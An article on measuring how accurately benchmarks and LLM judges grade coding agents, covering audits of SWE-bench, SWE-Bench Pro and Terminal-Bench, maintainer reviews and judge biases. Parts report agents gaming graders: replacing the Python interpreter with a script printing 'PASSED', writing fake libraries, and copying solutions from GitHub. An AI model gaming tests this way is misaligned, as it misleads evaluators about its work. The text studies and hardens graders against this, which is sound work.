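The rates can differ because agents write code differently. Tests that require a helper function to have a particular name will reject more work from an agent that tends to use other names, and less from one that can reproduce the human fix from its training data.

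To measure r and a, someone has to check failing runs as well as passing ones. Here is an invented check of 100 runs:

| | Grader passed it | Grader failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 54 | 8 |
| Incorrect work | 6 | 32 |

The false rejection rate is 8 out of 62, or 13%, and the false acceptance rate is 6 out of 38, or 16%. A team that checks only the passes learns that 6 out of 60 are wrong, which gives neither rate. The score of 60% is close to the true rate of 62%, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

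*CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code written by language models, audited its tasks, repaired the faulty ones and regraded the same 1,890 programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%), but 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the number of passes rose by only four. Anyone who used the old verdicts to study which programs fail, and why, would have been misled far more often than the change in the total suggests.

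### Correct code that fails, and broken code that passes

The tests in SWE-bench come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so the person who wrote them usually knew what the fix looked like. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. In the issue, pylint-4551, a user asks for the diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The human fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. An agent can produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail if its code has no function with that name, because the test file stops with an error before running any tests. SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove tasks like this, but this one passed both those filters and the human screening for SWE-bench Verified.

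A strict test can also require a result that the issue doesn't specify. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django issue about a date form that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The tests require the repaired form to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

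Other tests check for features that the agent was not asked for. In sympy-18199, a task from the Python mathematics library SymPy, the agent must fix a function that misses zero as a solution when solving equations in modular arithmetic. The human pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives only the description of the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

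Tests can also have the opposite fault of covering too little. In a task about Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results so the program doesn't have to fetch them again. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that saves nothing and always reports that it found nothing passes them all.

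Finally, a prompt can mislead the agent. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that its task `query-optimize` asked for a database query in PostgreSQL while the tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different system. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same task's tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention.

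Low coverage lets more incorrect solutions pass, while the other faults mostly cause correct solutions to fail. The same fault can often be blamed on either the tests or the prompt. For example, in February 2026 OpenAI called tests of unrequested features "wide" tests, and in July it renamed the category "underspecified prompts".

### How common the faults are

OpenAI's February audit covered the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced specific implementation details, in 18.8% they checked features the task had not requested, and 5.1% had other problems.

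The 59.4% does not extend to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only those that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. The formula shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct work and accepts no incorrect work. False rejections then make up about 5% of the failures of an agent that truly succeeds half the time, but 49% of the failures of one that truly succeeds 95% of the time. A grader that is accurate enough for weak agents may therefore be too inaccurate for strong ones.

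The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which sets a rough minimum of 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. Brand and Denain's June 2025 estimate was lower, at between 5% and 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the whole set. Epoch AI, which published their estimate, has since changed its assessment and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

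Both audits started from failures, so they are good at finding false rejections but miss nearly all false acceptances, because an incorrect change that passes never appears among the failures.

Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They gave two LLM judges each task's issue and tests, and asked whether the tests would accept every reasonable fix that a competent developer might write without seeing the tests or the original fix. They flagged a task only if both judges said no, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. On tasks whose status was already clear from human reviews and agents' results, the judges caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Using the pass-rate formula to correct the 23% for these error rates gives about 22%. But the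 error rates come from clear cases, and borderline tasks are probably harder to judge.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. From the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, they took 2,186 changes that had failed the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks without breaking any regression test. A language model then loosened only the test requirements that the issue didn't specify, and 61% of the changes passed. Because loosening any test lets more changes pass, they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% passed, and most of the passing changes they inspected were incomplete fixes. The share of correct work among the 2,186 is therefore probably well below 61%, though still large.

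OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter checked the prompts, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decisions. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The reviews differed most over low test coverage, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts could be underestimates.

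The same benchmark's makers found a similar figure when they repaired it. They changed or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Of those 480, 212 tasks (29% of the original set) had a fault in the prompt or the tests, and most of the rest had defects in the grading software or the test environment.

### What a top score of 80.3% implies

By July 2026, the best published score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the agent with that score must have passed some of the broken ones, since otherwise it could not have scored above about 70%. This is an inference from the two numbers, not something OpenAI reports.

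Agents can evidently pass some of the broken tasks. Even if the top agent solved every sound task, those supply only 70 points, so the other 10.3 must come from passing at least a third of the broken ones. If it solved only 95% of the sound tasks, it passed nearly half of the broken ones.

Low-coverage tests accept incomplete work, which explains some of those passes but not all. By the engineers' count, broken tasks make up 34.1% of the benchmark, so at least 14.4 of the 80.3 points come from them. Low-coverage tasks could supply at most 9.4 of those points. By the agent-assisted count, at least 7.7 points come from broken tasks, and low-coverage tasks could supply at most 4.1. The other passes must come from tasks with strict tests or defective prompts, where an agent can succeed by guessing what the maintainers would do, by following conventions in the surrounding code, or by knowing the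 answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The agent's score of 80.3 combines sound tasks it solved, flawed tasks it passed for good reasons and flawed tasks it passed for bad ones, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each. It would therefore be wrong to divide 80.3 by 70 and conclude that the agent had mastered the benchmark, or to subtract 30 points from its score.

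On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. The agent, the list of tasks and the grading all changed, so the 19-point increase doesn't measure the effect of the old faults. Individual repairs are better evidence of that effect. One task asked the agent to list the applications on a Mac, and its tests expected the name `Sample` where the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. No agent had solved it until the makers added an instruction to drop the ending, after which all five systems they tested did. They studied 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which every earlier configuration had failed. The leading systems now all solve 15 of the 27.

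### Rankings before and after repair

Faulty tasks do not always change which agent comes out ahead. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Of those 28, 57% had instructions that disagreed with the tests, 43% relied on outside software or a web page that had changed since the release, and 29% had a faulty environment, such as one with too little memory. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect. The repaired set came out as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026.

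Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the order barely moved. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents. The result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, this corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places, and the largest move was three places.

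One reason is that the repairs moved most agents' scores by similar amounts. On the line of best fit, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the new one. Another is that the agents' original scores were far apart, with two below 40%, so a shift of a few points could not reverse a thirty-point gap.

The exceptions to the fitted line matter to anyone choosing between closely ranked agents. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the line predicts and climbed three places, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness gained less than predicted. The two weakest agents lost points because some repairs made the tests stricter and these agents could rarely solve the hard tasks that the other repairs had made solvable. Five tasks with repaired tests accounted for 63% of the change in pass rates on the 28 tasks; their pass rates rose from 15% or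 less to over 50%.

Aggarwal and Hu found much more movement on SWE-bench Verified. If every change that passed their loosened tests counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. They also cite SWE-ABS, a study of the opposite fault, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes that had passed, and all 30 submissions changed rank. These results are less dramatic than they sound, because a change of rank can be a single place and the gains are upper bounds. The gains also differ by at most 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, which could move a submission ten places only if the submissions were close together from the start.

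The two findings are compatible because faulty grading mostly preserves the order of agents whose scores are far apart but scrambles the order of those whose scores are close. A stable ranking is therefore enough to identify the leading group or discard the weakest agents.

It is not enough for someone who needs the rate itself, for example to decide whether an agent may change code without human review or to forecast how much work it will save. A company testing its own instructions for agents should be careful too, even though it compares the same agent with itself. Suppose the new instructions tell the agent to use the current names of the SDK's functions, but the tests still check for the old names. The instructions then raise both p and r, so the score can fall even though the agent's work has improved.

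### Changes that pass the tests and changes that maintainers would merge

All of these audits check whether the tests correctly assess what the code does. A project's maintainers also need a change to be one they can read, keep working for years and fit later changes around.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether maintainers would accept code that passes a benchmark's tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026. It paid four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by agents for 95 tasks. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they would any others, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them, and accepted each one or requested revisions. The main analysis uses their decisions only for agent changes that had passed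 the benchmark's tests and counts all other agent changes as rejected.

Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes, which earlier maintainers had merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Averaged over five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

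The 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so by the usual approximation the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The evidence supports the direction of the gap well, but not its exact size.

The reviewers rejected some changes because they did not properly fix the issue, some because they broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, even though they worked. All three kinds are false acceptances by the tests if "correct" means that the project could merge the change, but only the first two are if it means that the code works. GPT-5 did markedly worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so two agents with the same test score can leave reviewers with different amounts of work.

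METR emphasizes that the comparison between agents and people is unequal. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks normally run on proposed changes, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. METR made the review more lenient by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests.

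METR assumes that maintainers would not have merged any change that fails the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes from 27 tasks, and found a false rejection on only one task. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's older agents failed many tasks because their code was wrong. METR also did not choose the 31 changes at random.

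METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had found a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four that had passed the human-written tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the human-written tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person could finish each of these four in 26 minutes. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so an unmergeable change can still save most of the work.

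The newest agent in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was almost indistinguishable from noise when METR included only models that were state of the art at release. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its running list of shorter studies, contained no repeat of the study with newer agents. The 24-point gap is therefore good evidence that test results and maintainers' judgments can differ widely, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much they differ for current models.

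### Running the code and reading it

A grader can run the agent's code or inspect it, and each method misses faults that the other catches. Inspecting code cannot reliably show that it works. Microsoft's text checks, for instance, passed projects that did not compile. A company testing whether agents can add a login page with its SDK would run the code by compiling the application, starting it, and trying to sign in with the right password and then a wrong one.

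Experienced reviewers can also approve code that does not do what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that coding agents said would make software faster. Of the 30 it measured, 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 produced no significant gain or made performance worse. The changes often came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they provided no evidence of an improvement. A maintainer's approval is a good standard for whether a project wants the code, but evaluators need to measure the code's speed to know whether it is faster.

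Audits of benchmarks also show the limits of reading code without running it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a language model to compare each prompt with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and this flagged 161 tasks. It also ran four agent configurations on every task and studied the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the reading had missed, because some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Buchanan and colleagues used LLM auditors to identify Terminal-Bench tasks that outside changes had broken, but the auditors often disagreed. Running the reference solution resolved the disagreements, because if a known-correct solution no longer passes, something must have changed.

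Running an agent's code reveals little about its quality. Cognition gives an example from FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so no test of that text would detect the problem. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will be separated from the rest. FrontierCode fails the change for this, which is right for a maintainer but a false rejection for someone who only wants the warnings to appear.

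FrontierCode runs tests for correct behavior and commands that build the project and check its style. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. Of those 28 performance fixes, 17 would not have passed this check. FrontierCode limits which files the agent may change, and an LLM judge, which makes errors of its own, assesses the quality of the code. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a change that fails any blocker scores zero, however well it does on the other criteria.

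Adding a required criterion can lower the rate of false acceptance but never the rate of false rejection. If a change must satisfy ten criteria and each independently rejects 2% of correct work, together they reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of correct work. It therefore makes sense to fail a change only for faults that would stop the evaluator from using the code, and to report other faults separately.

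Graders that run code also need protection from the agent. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could pass without editing any of the project's code by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". The benchmark's makers built an agent that did this. In real runs, some agents that could not download a library wrote a fake one and passed. The new version copies only the agent's change into a fresh environment and runs the tests there, so these fakes fail. Fakes inside the change itself can still pass, so the makers also inspect the changes.

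### Testing and repairing a grader

Before trusting a grader, an evaluator can give it work whose quality is already known:

| Trial submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | Broken environment or tests |
| The untouched workspace | Fail | Tests that do not check the requested change |
| A different, valid solution | Pass | Overly strict tests |
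| A plausible but incomplete solution | Fail | Low coverage |

The first two trials are easy to automate and easy to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* applies them to every task. The Pylint task passes both because the human fix contains `get_annotation` and the old code does not. Cognition covers the last two by having each task's author write a valid solution that differs from the original, then try to pass with bad work, as a lazy programmer would. It reports that FrontierCode misjudges 81% less often than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement it gives 81% as the reduction in false acceptances alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

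Language models make this kind of audit much less work, but people still have to confirm the results. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the maintainers eventually repaired only 57% of the tasks that the audit software flagged, and the software missed 29% of the tasks they repaired. The engineers who reviewed the flags on SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours on 200 tasks, about two hours each. At that rate, a company could review 20 tasks of its own in a week.

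An evaluator who finds an overly strict test can either loosen it or keep it and state the missing requirement in the prompt. Loosening the test risks letting bad work through. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, a test that had required a particular file path came to accept any absolute path containing "pylint", including wrong ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* changed the prompts instead. For each repair, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The benchmark dropped any task whose test checked how the original programmer had happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would have given away the answer.

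Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements added an exact value, a piece of text or the form of a function to the prompt. These additions make the grading fairer, but they also make the task less realistic, because developers rarely give an agent such details. A company that wants to keep its prompts short can instead write tests that check only what a user would notice, such as whether the login page rejects a wrong password, and accept any code that achieves it.

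## Whether two graders would reach the same verdict

A criterion is unambiguous if any competent grader who applies it to the same output reaches the same verdict. Anthropic's similar standard for whole tasks is that two experts working separately should agree on whether a run passed. One grader repeating the same verdict doesn't show that another would reach it. If the criterion is "the code is readable", one reviewer may pass every function of up to 50 lines while another fails every function over 20. Both are consistent, but they disagree about every function of 21 to 50 lines.

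An unambiguous criterion can still be inaccurate in the sense of the previous section. Here are four criteria for an application that needs a working login page:

| | Tracks whether login works | Does not track whether login works |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | After a wrong password, the user sees an error and stays signed out | The code contains the name of the SDK's login function |
| Ambiguous | Login works properly | The code looks professional |

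The search for the function's name is the most dangerous of the four because graders will all agree on whether the name appears, so the evaluator can't see the error in the results. The same was true of the earlier search for an SDK's name. Graders will disagree about what "looks professional" means, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong.

### Conditions for pass, fail and skip

Microsoft gives "The code should use proper error handling" as an example of a vague criterion. Its more precise version requires three things of the code: a try-catch block (code that intercepts errors) around every call to an external service, retries at growing intervals after a network error, and the original error code for the caller after an application error. Microsoft recommends a checklist in which each check has its own conditions for pass, fail and skip, where "skip" means that the check does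 not apply. For error handling, it might look like this:

| Check | Pass | Fail | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors | The program retries at growing intervals, then reports the failure | Any other response, such as a crash or endless retries | The program calls no external service |
| Application errors | The caller receives the original error code | The program drops or changes the code | The program calls no external service |

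Without a skip option, graders have to judge code that does not exist. If a program makes no external calls, one grader passes it because it has no mishandled calls, while another fails it because it has no code for handling them. Suppose 8 of 20 programs make no external calls and 6 of the other 12 pass. If graders can skip those 8, the score is 6 out of 12, or 50%. If they can't, the lenient grader reports 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the strict one reports 6 out of 20, or 30%, even though they agree on all 12 programs that make external calls.

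Too many skips leave too little data. If 16 of the 20 programs skip a check, each remaining verdict moves the score by 25 points. A badly chosen skip condition can also exempt programs that should fail. Microsoft's sample checklist for passwords and keys skips the check for leaked secrets when a program has no logging or error handling, which is reasonable because such a program has few places to leak them. But the same condition in a check of error handling would exempt the programs that lack it, and an agent could raise its score by leaving error handling out. The number of skips is therefore worth reporting next to the score.

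Microsoft advises skipping a verdict when it would be meaningless, not when it would be difficult. For difficult cases, Anthropic suggests letting an LLM judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so it doesn't invent a reason. The evaluator should count these answers separately from skips, because resolving them requires more evidence or a clearer criterion.

### Judges with the same gaps as the agent

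An LLM judge can be consistently wrong because it knows the technology no better than the agent does. Suppose the current version of a company's SDK requires applications to renew a login token every hour, but both models learned an older version that didn't, so the agent leaves out the renewal. If the criterion is "uses the SDK correctly", the judge relies on its outdated knowledge and passes the code every time. A criterion such as "the application requests a new token before the old one expires" supplies the missing knowledge.

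A model that does not know the SDK can't write good criteria for it either. Microsoft therefore wants a person to write the criteria for proprietary technology, or at least to correct a model's draft. It also says that a small judge model with detailed criteria can match a leading model with vague ones at a fraction of the cost. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements.

Detailed criteria do not help when the judge model cannot reliably perform the check they describe. Microsoft reports that one such failure in its own evaluation platform produced a week of bad data. The judge had to decide whether a project used a recent version of an SDK, but projects often list a range of versions: `^2.3.0` allows any version from 2.3.0 up to but not including 3.0.0, while `~2.3.0` allows only 2.3.x versions. The small judge model could find these entries but could not reliably compare them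 with the latest release, and rewording the criterion did not help. Microsoft now has the judge report the version it finds and uses an ordinary program to make the comparison.

In the other failure, Microsoft had asked the judge to combine its verdicts into a total score with a simple formula. The totals looked plausible but were sometimes wrong, and finding the mistakes meant rereading the judge's output. The judge now returns only a verdict and supporting evidence for each check, and code calculates the score. Its verdicts also became more consistent after this change. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends more generally that a model not be asked to judge anything code can determine, such as whether a file exists or a test passed.

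### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, an evaluator compares its verdicts with verdicts that people have already reached, and corrects whatever causes the differences. Combining the advice of Microsoft and Jarmak gives this procedure:

1. Collect real agent outputs and have at least two people label them independently. If the people disagree, revise the criterion and label fresh outputs.
2. Run the judge on the labeled outputs and investigate every disagreement.
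3. Run the judge several times on identical input and look for verdicts that change.
4. Test the final version on labeled outputs that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Repeat the process after any change to the criterion, the judge model, the harness or the way the judge sees the code.

Real outputs matter because agents do things that someone writing a criterion would not think of. Microsoft has seen agents put login code in a shared layer of the program, split one file into three, or choose an unexpected library. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gave its judge a rubric that human graders had already worked out, compared the judge's scores with theirs, and used the disagreements to specify what evidence each score needs and where one score ends and the next begins. On several of the qualities it graded, the judge then agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

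Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten labeled outputs, which is enough to expose unclear wording but not to measure how often the judge is wrong. A judge that gets all ten right could still be wrong about as many as 26% of outputs, at 95% confidence. Even a sample of 100 can be too small when defects are rare. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of outputs contain a clear defect, so a random sample of 100 includes about two, and missing one of them lowers the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests deliberately including many defective outputs, say 40, and then weighting the results by how common defects really are.

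According to Microsoft, when a judge and a person disagree, the criterion is almost always ambiguous, and an inconsistent judge needs a more specific criterion rather than a more capable model. But rewording did not fix Microsoft's own trouble with version numbers. The choice of model also affects consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judges changed their verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording is still a sensible first step because it takes little effort.

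A grader may also repeat its verdicts more consistently when the questions are narrow. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 general prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and the overall winner never changed. *SWE Atlas* had Claude Opus 4.5 apply 510 narrow yes-or-no checks to answers about code, five times each, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the checks. The two tests also used different models, subjects and numbers of repeats, so the narrow checks may explain only part of the difference.

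### Agreement beyond chance

The share of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading when most outputs pass. Jarmak illustrates this with 100 outputs and two graders, who might be an expert and an LLM judge:

| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 85 | 5 |
| Expert failed it | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 outputs. But each of them passes 90% of the outputs, so they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for failures, or 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieved:

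kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The value here is low, and if the expert is right, the judge passed five of the ten bad outputs, a false acceptance rate of 50%. Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

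Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If the expert and the judge had each passed half of the 100 outputs and still disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.80. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with people who had labeled whether coding agents overstepped their limits. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 on damage to the environment and −0.02 on the exhaustion of computing resources. Raw agreement on the last two was high because violations were rare and most verdicts were "no violation". There were too few violations to tell whether the judge would catch them. An evaluator should therefore report the false acceptance and false rejection rates alongside kappa, with the number of outputs used to calculate each.

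Each figure also depends on which outputs it includes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and report that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie. The same agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 in an evenly balanced choice between two answers, so ties probably account for part of the gap between agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance.

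### How well LLM judges assess code

Early LLM judges were poor at judging whether code was correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) asked eight models whether programs were correct and compared their answers with test results. GPT-4 did best, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It tended to overlook bugs and missing features.

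Newer models agree with human graders much more closely when the questions are specific. In *SWE Atlas*, people and three LLM judges applied 200 checks to agents' work, including written answers, tests and reorganized code. Agreement with the people, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Agreement is lower for qualities that are harder to define. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared an LLM judge's assessments of 100 code review comments with those of two people. The judge's kappa with the people was 1.0 for civility and 0.85 for relevance, but 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity.

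People also disagree with one another about some of these qualities. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to saved changes). Six people rated how well 400 commit messages described the changes, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages.

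To compare model judges with people fairly, He and colleagues measured how closely each human rater matched the median of the others. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several graders and ordered scales. For the descriptions in commit messages, people scored 0.65, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.54, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47 and GPT-5.5 0.45. For readability, people scored 0.40 and the three models between 0.17 and 0.19. Two methods that combine several judgments from a smaller model did as well as people on readability, but not on most other qualities.

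In a study by He and colleagues, an LLM judge appeared to beat the human raters on the code summaries that people disputed most. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreement to pick out the disputed summaries. That person appeared to beat the other raters by a similar margin, so the judge's lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment. The study did not cover whether code is correct, but it suggests that a criterion like "the code is readable" will remain ambiguous whether a person or an LLM applies it, unless the evaluator breaks it into narrower checks.

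Judges also react to things other than the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges pick the better of two pieces of code and added misleading notes without changing the code. On a task involving tests written by models, a GPT-based judge's accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the notes called one candidate plain and credited the other with rich formatting and engaging trivia. An agent's description of its own work could sway a judge in the same way, so it's safer to withhold that description unless a criterion depends on it.

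A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the candidates. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with developers' preferences and found that sensitivity to order caused a gap of 8% to 24% between two measures of accuracy for leading models. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, yet their choices between first and second position were 12.5 and 19.2 points away from an even split. Swapping the candidates reveals the bias, and applying a checklist to one output at a time avoids it.

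### Judges that favor their own model family

A judge may also favor work by models from its own family, as when a Claude judge grades a Claude agent. This gives some agents a higher false acceptance rate than others, which can change their ranking.

A judge model's preference for its own family is hard to measure because a model that rates its family highly may be right. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by holding the candidate fixed and comparing the judges. They used four families of older open-weight models and general prompts rather than code. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. When they instead compared how a single judge treated different families, the result mostly reflected answer quality, and the strongest family looked the most biased.

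Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested self-preference on code. They asked judge models whether programs written for 177 problems passed each hidden test, then ran the tests to get the true answers. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but its ratio was about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95% of the time and had a ratio of about 1.8, while several weaker models were close to 1.

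A ratio of 20 could mean that GPT-5 wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', so it need not have passed most of its own. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio even without favoritism. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. Difficulty therefore probably explains some of the original ratio, but a large preference remained. In a separate test on following instructions, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the preference but did not remove it.

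A judge that agrees closely with experts can still favor agents built on its own model family. *SWE Atlas* chose Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge because its verdicts were closest to people's, and uses it to grade agents built on both Claude and GPT models. GPT-5.4 still came first, with 43.5% to 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but if the judge favors Claude by a few points, GPT-5.4's true lead is larger. An evaluator can check by regrading a sample with a judge from a third family and seeing whether the gap between the agents changes. This matters less when a company compares one agent with and without its instructions, because any preference for the agent's model family would apply in both conditions.

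### Whether detailed checklists punish unexpected solutions

A more exact checklist seems more likely to fail a good solution that its author did not foresee, much as strict tests do. Anthropic found that checking whether agents took particular steps in a particular order was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not expected. In one simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the evaluation after finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result.

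The objection applies to Microsoft's precise version of the error-handling criterion. An agent might send every external call through a library with built-in retries, which handles errors just as well as a try-catch block around each call. A judge that followed the criterion literally would fail this program. The two checks in the table above would pass it, because they describe what the program does after an error, not how its code is arranged. A criterion can therefore be exact about the result and leave the design open. But the check for retries is fair only if the prompt or common practice calls for them. A small tool run by hand could reasonably report the error at once and stop.

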